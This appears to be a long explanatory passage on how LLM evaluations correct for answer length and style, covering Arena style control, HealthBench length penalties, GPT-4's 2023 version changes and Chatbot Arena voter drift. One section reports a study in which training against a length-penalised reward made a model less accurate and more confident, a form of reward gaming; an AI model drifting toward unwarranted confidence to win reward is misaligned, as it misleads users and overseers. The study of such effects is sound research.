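LMSYS scaled the features to make these coefficients comparable. If the scaling gave each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival wins 56 percent of the time.

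Length has by far the largest coefficient. When LMSYS left length out, the formatting coefficients became two to four times as large, most likely because longer answers have more formatting. The length coefficient can likewise include the effect of anything that tends to come with length, such as better content.

The next table shows how the overall ranks changed. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
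|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

ChatGPT-4o stayed first and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed second, but Grok-2 fell from joint second to fifth with controls for both length and formatting. Formatting affected Claude 3 Opus's rank more than length did, even though the formatting coefficients were smaller, because rank also depends on how much a model's answers differ from its rivals' in length and formatting. With both controls, Llama 3.1 405B kept its overall rank and rose only from fourth to third on difficult prompts, although LMSYS writes that it rose substantially.

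Arena, as the site is now called, has since extended the method. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats in May 2026. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias. Arena still publishes a style-controlled ranking of text models. The user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that the published data lacked a recent Gemini model, and a maintainer added it.

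Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, based on votes by users of its own chat application. An answer won 20 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67 percent when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Scale controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, and controlling for formatting alone moved o3, which often answers in plain text, from ninth to fifth.

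The control for loading time is harder to justify. Users seemed to prefer slower answers, and Scale suggests that they associate a longer wait with more careful thought. But some models are slow because they reason before answering, and the reasoning may make the answer better. This control alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh, and some of that drop may be a penalty for reasoning that improved its answers.

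### A fixed price per character

HealthBench Professional, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2026, uses a fixed rate instead of fitting a correction to votes. It has 525 tasks from real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot, each with its own rubric. Heo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, give the formula:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000)$$

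The score $s$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\ell$ is the length of the final answer in characters, excluding hidden reasoning. On a 100-point scale, an answer loses 2.94 points per 1,000 characters above 2,000 and gains points at the same rate if it is shorter than 2,000.

Suppose one answer scores 60 points in 2,000 characters and another scores 63 in 3,500. The first stays at 60, while the second loses 1,500 × 0.00294 = 4.4 points and drops to 58.6, so it now ranks below the first. A three-point lead offsets the penalty for only 1,020 extra characters, or about 170 English words.

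*InclusionMed* (2026) adds that the adjustment applies to each answer before averaging, and that limits apply only to the final average. A 5,000-character answer that earned nothing therefore counts as −8.8 instead of zero, so a model is still penalized for length when its answer is wrong.

The rate differs between tests. For HealthBench Hard, Heo and colleagues use a rate 2.7 times as high, which would lower the 63-point answer's score to 51.2.

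Such a penalty can change which training method looks better. Heo and colleagues trained a medical model on rubrics in two ways. In one, a judge marked each criterion separately and the reward combined the marks. In the other, the judge gave a single score for the whole rubric.

| Reward during training | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment | Average length implied by the two scores |
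|---|---|---|---|
| Separate marks | 68.3 | 44.6 | about 10,100 characters |
| Single score | 64.1 | 53.5 | about 5,600 characters |

If each criterion were marked separately, the model could nearly always earn a little more by covering another one. Heo and colleagues chose a single score, which they suggest stops rising once further criteria no longer change the judge's overall opinion.

Developers can also shorten their system's answers to reduce a length penalty. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical system that passes each question through several LLM steps. Its answers averaged 4,383 characters until the researchers set a limit of 3,000 and told it to cut filler but keep details such as doses, thresholds and warning signs. The average fell to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

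Cutting 1,594 characters reduced the penalty by 4.7 points, but the score rose by only one point. If both reported scores include the penalty, as the paper indicates, the score before the penalty fell from about 68.7 to 65.0. The shorter answers apparently lost some content that the rubric rewarded, despite the instruction to keep it.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the reported score fell from 67.7 to 65.9. A footnote reverses the two numbers, but the abstract and the table of versions both give 65.9 for the shorter version. The changes are also small compared with the standard error of about 2.3 points, although part of that error cancels when both versions answer the same questions.

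Very short answers scored poorly even though the penalty favoured them. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 47 points, compared with 68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. Cruz and Rey-Blanco say the shortest answers left out facts that the rubric required.

### Estimating the price from short and long answers

A fixed rate needs supporting evidence. According to *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI estimated the relationship between score and length by comparing different levels of verbosity. Zhao, Yang and colleagues used a similar approach for their own medical test, published in November 2026.

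The researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max 406 cases, some short clinical scenarios and others real laboratory reports. Each model interpreted every case three times, once after a plain request, once when asked to be concise but complete, and once when asked for detail. Between the concise and detailed requests, the median answer length rose from about 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen.

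For each model and type of case, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the three average scores and lengths. The table gives the slopes on a 100-point scale.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Short scenarios | 7.9 points per 1,000 characters | 4.2 |
| Laboratory reports | 5.2 | 5.7 |

The average of the four is 5.8 points per 1,000 characters. The researchers applied this rate to all ten tested models, counting from the median answer length for each type of case (1,151 characters for the short scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory reports). The ranking on the laboratory reports didn't change. On the short scenarios, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.93, and different models took second and fifth place.

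This design is better than fitting a regression to existing answers because the same model answers the same case at every length, so differences between models or cases can't produce the slope. But a request for detail adds content as well as words. Zhao, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their slope combines the two, and treat the adjusted scores as a check on the ranking, not as scores with the effect of length removed.

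The rate was also almost twice as high for DeepSeek as for Qwen on the short scenarios, so a single rate probably overcorrects some models and undercorrects others. It can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 2.9 points per 1,000 characters, because these answers were in Chinese, and a Chinese character usually carries much more meaning than an English letter.

### When the longer answer earned its score

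A judge is right to prefer a longer answer if it covers important side effects of a drug that a shorter one misses. If a model often wins this way, a regression will link its wins to the length of its answers, and correcting for length will take away credit for the extra content.

Dubois and colleagues treat length as one way a model influences the judge, and they try to measure the influence that remains when length is held equal. This works if the extra length is only padding, but it often includes useful content, and the regression can't distinguish the two. They list as a limitation that their method assumes evaluators want to compare models at equal length. LMSYS acknowledges a similar limitation in style control, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better.

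A rubric awards points only for what it lists, so if the grader is accurate, a longer answer with a higher score contains more of what the doctors wanted. In that case there is no bias to remove, and the length penalty is better understood as a way to account for the extra time a longer answer takes to read.

The penalty is small compared with the points that useful text can add. If a rubric has 20 points, meeting a two-point criterion adds 10 points on the 100-point scale, enough to offset the penalty for 3,400 characters. A paragraph that meets no criterion always lowers the score. The penalty also removes some of the undeserved points that lenient graders give to long answers.

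A fixed length penalty still treats very different questions alike. An allowance of 2,000 characters is generous for a question about a single dose but tight for a treatment plan with several drugs. Publishing scores with and without the penalty, as Heo and colleagues do, at least lets readers see when a ranking depends on it. A model that leads on both scores is a safe choice for most purposes. If the two scores rank the models differently, the better choice depends on whether the reader needs a complete answer or one short enough to read between patients.

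*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the right length for an answer is often undefined until someone states it. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff, for example, could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper therefore adds a word limit to each AlpacaEval prompt, set to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and a judge compares any other answer with that shortest one.

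Testing models with a length limit avoids having to estimate what a model would have written at another length. It also reveals failures to follow the limit, which a statistical correction would miss. One version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49 percent of prompts. But the test measures whether a model follows the limit as well as the quality of its answers, so a very good answer that is one word too long loses to a mediocre one that fits. A judge can also still favour the longer of two answers within the limit.

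### Corrected scores can still move

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also reports that length instructions moved a model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 23 to 29 percent. That is about half the change that Dubois and colleagues had found for the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. A gap of a few points between two models can therefore come from differences in their prompts, even after the length correction.

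The finding doesn't show how much of the six points is bias. Length instructions change what a model includes, and the better-scoring answers may have been more useful. Researchers would have to check the content of both sets of answers to find out. Until then, a developer who compares two models should give both the same length instruction, because the correction may not cancel the effect of different instructions.

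### When training moves the bias elsewhere

Correcting a score is riskier in training, because the model adapts to whatever the corrected score rewards. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to earn high scores from a reward model. In some runs they subtracted a penalty for every token. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the largest penalty.

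| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA (factual questions without options) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became less accurate and more confident. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

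When a correction stops a model from gaining reward through one surface feature, training can push it towards another that the reward model also scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, since phrases like "I'm not sure" take up tokens, and reward models already tend to give higher scores to answers without them.

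Training without the penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes. But this result doesn't show that overconfidence caused the errors. A rise of 0.04 in stated confidence looks too small to explain a 15-point loss in accuracy, and the shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that the model needed. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect could differ with other models.

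A correction can also seem to remove the effect of length in a test but fail in use. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that adjusts reward scores to make them independent of length. On a mixed collection of AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average size of the correlation with length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. Among answers to the same question, however, four of the five now gave longer answers lower scores, and in three of those four the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. On school maths problems, choosing the answer with the highest corrected score lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

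The researchers prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes something useful. The same corrected reward can have any of these effects, depending on which model is trained on it. None of the 30 published studies on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out the bad outcomes.

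Developers still have reason to correct length bias, since an uncorrected reward can encourage padding. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the answers that models produce under it, with at least two different starting models. They also recommend reporting correctness together with any change in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Developers who tune a model to climb a leaderboard create much the same pressure as training it directly on the score. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena do at least score the finished model's answers, but neither reports whether the model became more confident or more flattering as its developers made it more concise.

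## How has the choice of measure changed verdicts on new model versions?

In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at several tasks within three months. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts that headlines then asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. The answer depended heavily on how the researchers scored the tests.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

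Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. The table shows four of their tests.

| Test | GPT-4, share correct | GPT-4, answer length | GPT-3.5, share correct | GPT-3.5, answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 84.0% → 51.1% | 638 → 4 characters | 49.6% → 76.2% | up 22% |
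| Counting "happy" numbers (a puzzle about digits) | 83.6% → 35.2% | 2,164 → 10 characters | 30.6% → 48.2% | up more than 60% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% → 82.4% | much shorter | down 0.8 points | much longer |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% → 37.8% | shorter | down almost 9 points | up 30% |

Length and accuracy moved in the same direction in five of these eight comparisons and in opposite directions in three. On the medical exam, both models lost accuracy, although GPT-4's answers got shorter and GPT-3.5's got longer. GPT-3.5's loss was small, but it changed its answer on 27.9 percent of the exam questions, fixing some old mistakes and making slightly more new ones.

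GPT-4's shorter answers on the two number puzzles did reflect a real problem. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version wrote out, but the June version usually gave only a final answer. When the prompt for the prime test asked for just "yes" or "no", the March version got 59.6 percent right and the June version 51.0 percent, so most of the 33-point gap in the table came from the missing reasoning.

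GPT-3.5 improved on primes for a different reason, which is that by June it put its reasoning before its answer. In March it tended to write "No" before reasoning, so it could reach the right conclusion and still get no credit.

Format also explains some of GPT-4's large gain on the Wikipedia questions. The model answered them through a program that accepted replies only in a fixed format. In one example, the March version found the right answer but ignored the format, and the program returned an error.

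The format of its replies made the newer version look worse on the coding test. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, told them to return only code, and sent each reply straight to the site's automatic grader.

| | March, as written | June, as written | March, extra text removed | June, extra text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
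| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

The June versions put Markdown marks around their code. Chat windows use these marks to format code, but the grader couldn't run code that included them. With the marks removed, the June version of GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 problems, up from 26 for the earlier version.

The two verdicts are useful to different users. A company whose software ran GPT-4's replies directly as code would have seen most of them fail in June, while a person copying code out of a chat window would probably have noticed a small improvement at most.

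### Had GPT-4 lost ability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the first version of the paper in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). The paper's first version had not checked whether the code was correct after the extra marks were removed. Its maths test also used only prime numbers, so the right answer was always yes.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The June version had looked terrible in the original paper because that paper tested only primes, and it would have looked excellent if tested only on these composites. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the paper gave no evidence of lost ability.

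The revised paper includes 500 composites, and the March version still scores higher, at 84.0 percent to 51.1 percent. The two results are compatible because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen, Zaharia and Zou sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95 percent of which have a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognise many of these easy composites, while the June version called nearly every number composite, including the primes.

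So users who asked GPT-4 this kind of question in June got worse answers. The model may still have been able to give better ones, since a different prompt might have made it show its working again. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed three hard problems in evaluating LLMs, one of which was that a test may measure the prompt and not the model. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

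### A successor that was longer and better

GPT-4 was a clear improvement on the ChatGPT models before it, and it wrote more. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023), people with the necessary training rated every answer to a set of maths prompts by hand, from 1 (misses the question) to 5 (perfect). Many of the prompts were at university level.

Two versions of ChatGPT from January 2023 averaged 3.20 and 3.29 on 709 prompts, while GPT-4 averaged 4.15 on a selection of 170. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because the selection has ten prompts from each of 17 files that differ greatly in size. But GPT-4 got almost twice as many perfect ratings as the older versions on the same 170 prompts.

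GPT-4's answers were longer because it added context that ChatGPT usually left out. Frieder and colleagues found that this context often improved GPT-4's ratings but sometimes made its answers harder to read. Someone comparing the two models by word count would have picked GPT-4, the better model, but might have picked ChatGPT if they judged only by ease of reading.

OpenAI had promised that the second January version of ChatGPT would be better at maths. The average score hardly moved, and about as many answers received a 4 as before, but fewer than half of them were to prompts that had received a 4 under the first version. The average did not show that the update had changed which problems ChatGPT could handle.

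### A version tuned for votes

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta released.

Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "customized" for human preference, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, changed their rules, and added the released version to the site. That version ranked 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

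The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell only from second to fifth with style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only a small part of the 30-place gap between the two versions. Voters may have liked the experimental version's tone, which style control doesn't measure, or its answers may have been more useful, but the rankings can't show which. Anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have got a different model from the one voters had ranked.

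### HealthBench scores from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI now publishes raw scores, length-adjusted scores and average response lengths for its health tests, so readers can compare a series of versions. The next table is from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and gives lengths in characters. Sol is the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, Terra is a cheaper model and Luna is the cheapest.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | Length | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Length | Professional, adjusted |
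|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.7 |
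| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 3,389 | 55.7 |

On HealthBench, the rankings by raw and adjusted score are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of only 0.06. After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 falls from first place to last, and GPT-5.6 Sol rises from seventh to joint second.

On HealthBench Professional, the length penalty doesn't change the ranking of the eight models. Their raw scores differ by up to 16 points, and their penalties by at most about 5. On HealthBench, raw scores differ by less than 9 points, but penalties differ by almost 15 because response lengths vary more and the penalty per character is twice as high.

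The ranking of models on HealthBench therefore depends heavily on the rate of the length penalty. OpenAI subtracts about 6.0 points per 1,000 characters. GPT-5.1 would still beat GPT-5.5 at any rate below 3.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol beats GPT-5.5 only at rates above 5.1. After OpenAI's adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.5 by half a point, and OpenAI sensibly describes the two models' results on this test as flat.

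The case for Sol as an improvement rests on HealthBench Professional, where it scored 6.9 raw points higher than GPT-5.5 with shorter answers, so no reasonable length penalty could reverse the gain. OpenAI also recommends this test over the older HealthBench. It believes HealthBench scores are close to the point where noise hides further progress, and says that gains on the Professional version have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better.

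A month later, OpenAI released different models for ChatGPT under the names GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while the July models stayed in use in its coding and work products. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" alone therefore doesn't identify which model someone tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives the August version of Sol an adjusted Professional score of 54.0, compared with 60.5 for the July version. The August model may also have run with less reasoning, so the gap may not be due to the model alone.

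The August version of Sol beat the model it replaced, GPT-5.5 Instant, on both raw and length-adjusted scores in all four health tests. OpenAI says that Luna also improved on every test, which is true of its adjusted scores, but its raw HealthBench score fell from 50.9 to 50.7. Luna's answers were 355 characters shorter, so adjusting for length turned that loss into a gain of 1.9 points.

A more direct check of correctness supports the upgrade. A grading model with web access checked answers to three sets of difficult prompts for factual errors. Sol's error rates were roughly 60 percent lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60 percent lower on medical, legal and financial prompts, and about 30 percent lower on the other two sets. These figures don't depend on any choice of length penalty, although the grader can make mistakes.

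The software company Vellum listed launch-day, length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later revised Astra's HealthBench results to correct a misconfiguration, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so Astra's 2.9-point lead is not a reliable basis for comparing the two models.

Vellum also lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 and the newer Fable 5.1 at 56.6. An adjusted score alone can't show whether the newer model's answers had worse content or were just longer. At the Professional rate, about 1,460 extra characters would account for the whole difference.

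### Do newer models write more?

In their test of padding, Borisov and colleagues found no consistent increase from one generation of models to the next, which makes length harder to interpret. Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer models padded slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21. If there were no trend, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 12 percent of the time.

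GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, padded its answers least of all 76 models. It wrote about 23 unnecessary characters, averaged over the test's three kinds of prompt, compared with 51 for GPT-4 and 87 for GPT-5.2. On short factual questions alone, however, GPT-5 did best, with 8.5. Whether OpenAI's newer models are wordier therefore depends on the questions.

### The same model in the app and the API

The same version of a model can write quite differently depending on how people access it. Most researchers use an API, which lets their own software send questions to the model. Most of the public uses an app such as ChatGPT, which may add hidden instructions and other features.

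In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 patients' questions to two OpenAI models through both routes, three times each. They also tested ChatGPT Health, the app's feature for personal health questions, which responded to 42 of the 50.

| Model and route | Average words | Flesch-Kincaid grade | List items per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, API | 268 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
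| GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | 377 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | 373 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4, API | 425 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, ChatGPT | 451 | 11.8 | 0.4 |

By this formula, the app's answers were easier to read than the API's with GPT-5.3 but harder with GPT-5.4. A researcher therefore can't measure the difference between the app and the API once and use it to correct results for later versions.

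The measured growth in length also depends on whether the answers come from the API or ChatGPT. From GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, answers grew by 59 percent in the API but by 20 percent in ChatGPT. Comparing GPT-5.3 in the API with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT gives growth of 68 percent, while comparing GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 in the API gives 13 percent. None of these figures shows the effect of the model alone, because GPT-5.4 ran with extended reasoning and web search and GPT-5.3 had neither.

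The medical content varied much less than the style. Pu and colleagues counted the clinical concepts, such as tests and diagnoses, that each answer mentioned but the patient's question did not. For GPT-5.3, an API answer and a ChatGPT answer overlapped in these concepts by 0.615 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two answers through the same route overlapped by 0.653, so switching routes added little to the usual variation.

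For GPT-5.4, ChatGPT's answers were longer than the API's but contained slightly fewer added concepts, 6.7 compared with 7.4. Part of the extra length was a short introduction that the app displayed before each answer. The audit didn't check whether the advice was correct, so it can't show whether ChatGPT or the API gave patients better answers.

### Voters became harder to please

The changes described so far were in models, settings and tests. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows that the people who judge models change too.

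On Chatbot Arena, voters can pick one answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The researchers studied 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024. Each vote compared two models that did not change during that time, either because the company had published a fixed, dated version or because the weights were public.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the overall average was 17.1 percent. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

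Voters increasingly thought that neither answer was good enough, but those who did choose one kept much the same preferences in 2024. The stronger model's share of their votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month that year. It had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

Harder questions could also produce this pattern, but the rise was still clear, though smaller, at 1.30 points a month among easy questions in English with no follow-up. It also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, using a code based on each voter's internet address. People who started voting later were harsher from their first recorded vote. These results suggest that standards rose, but the data didn't include the text of the questions, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical prompts.

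Models across the whole site improved substantially. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023. But the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4 percent at the start and 20.6 percent at the end, so anyone who tracked only that share would have seen no progress.

This drift can reverse a verdict on a new version. Suppose users reject 17 percent of an old model's answers in January and 22 percent of its successor's in June. The successor looks 5 points worse. But if rejections of unchanged models rose by 1.71 points a month, users would have rejected about 25.6 percent of the old model's answers in June, 3.6 points more than the successor's.

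Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this kind of correction on 18 unchanged models. Rejections rose significantly for 17 of them, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. For each model, they then estimated each month's drift from pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

Their data end in August 2024, so standards may now be rising faster or more slowly. A current comparison would need its own reference models to measure how standards are changing.

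### A procedure for comparing two versions

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by planning the comparison in advance. Both versions should answer the same questions through the same route, with the same instructions, reasoning effort and access to tools. The evaluator should record the exact dated version of each model, because a name like GPT-5.6 Sol can refer to more than one version. Running each question several times helps separate a real change from random variation.

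A comparison of model versions should measure correctness first. Graders who don't know which version wrote an answer can check it against an expert's reference or a rubric. Format failures need a separate count, because a single score wouldn't distinguish wrong code from correct code with extra marks around it. The correct answers should also vary across questions, so that a model can't score well by always saying yes.

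Evaluators can report length alongside correctness for each kind of question. If they use a length-adjusted score in the comparison, they should also report the raw score and the average length.

Two checks show whether length affects the result. The first tests the grader by adding text with no new claims to some answers and grading them again. If the scores change, the grader is responding to length. The second tests the models by giving both versions the same length instruction and repeating the comparison. Because the instruction can change the content as well as the length, the evaluator should check correctness again.

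The last precaution is to include one or two frozen reference models in every round. If a reference model's score drops by three points between spring and autumn, the questions or the graders have probably changed. Models with public weights suit this purpose because nobody can withdraw them. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that in 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months. Saving the old answers also helps, because graders can rescore them alongside the new ones.

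Suppose an evaluator follows this procedure with 500 questions, and the new version's answers are 60 percent longer.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 380 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 45 | 35 |

The old version got 420 questions right, or 84 percent, and the new one got 425, or 85 percent. To find out whether this difference could be due to chance, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results like these. It ignores the 415 questions on which the versions were both right or both wrong, and asks whether the other 85 are split more unevenly than coin tosses would be. With $b$ questions that only the old version got right and $c$ that only the new one did, the test statistic is

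$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-45)^2}{40+45} = 0.29$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.59. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time, so the test provides no evidence that accuracy changed. A split of about 53 to 32 on the 85 questions where the versions differed would have been reasonable evidence of improvement.

The extra length doesn't affect the calculation, but a judge that prefers long answers might still choose the new version on most of the 380 questions that both versions got right. If those answers grew from 200 to 320 words, someone should check whether the added 120 words contain anything useful.

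The test doesn't prove that the versions are equally accurate either. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 4.6. If the versions kept disagreeing on 17 percent of questions, the evaluator would need about 13,000 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true one-point improvement.
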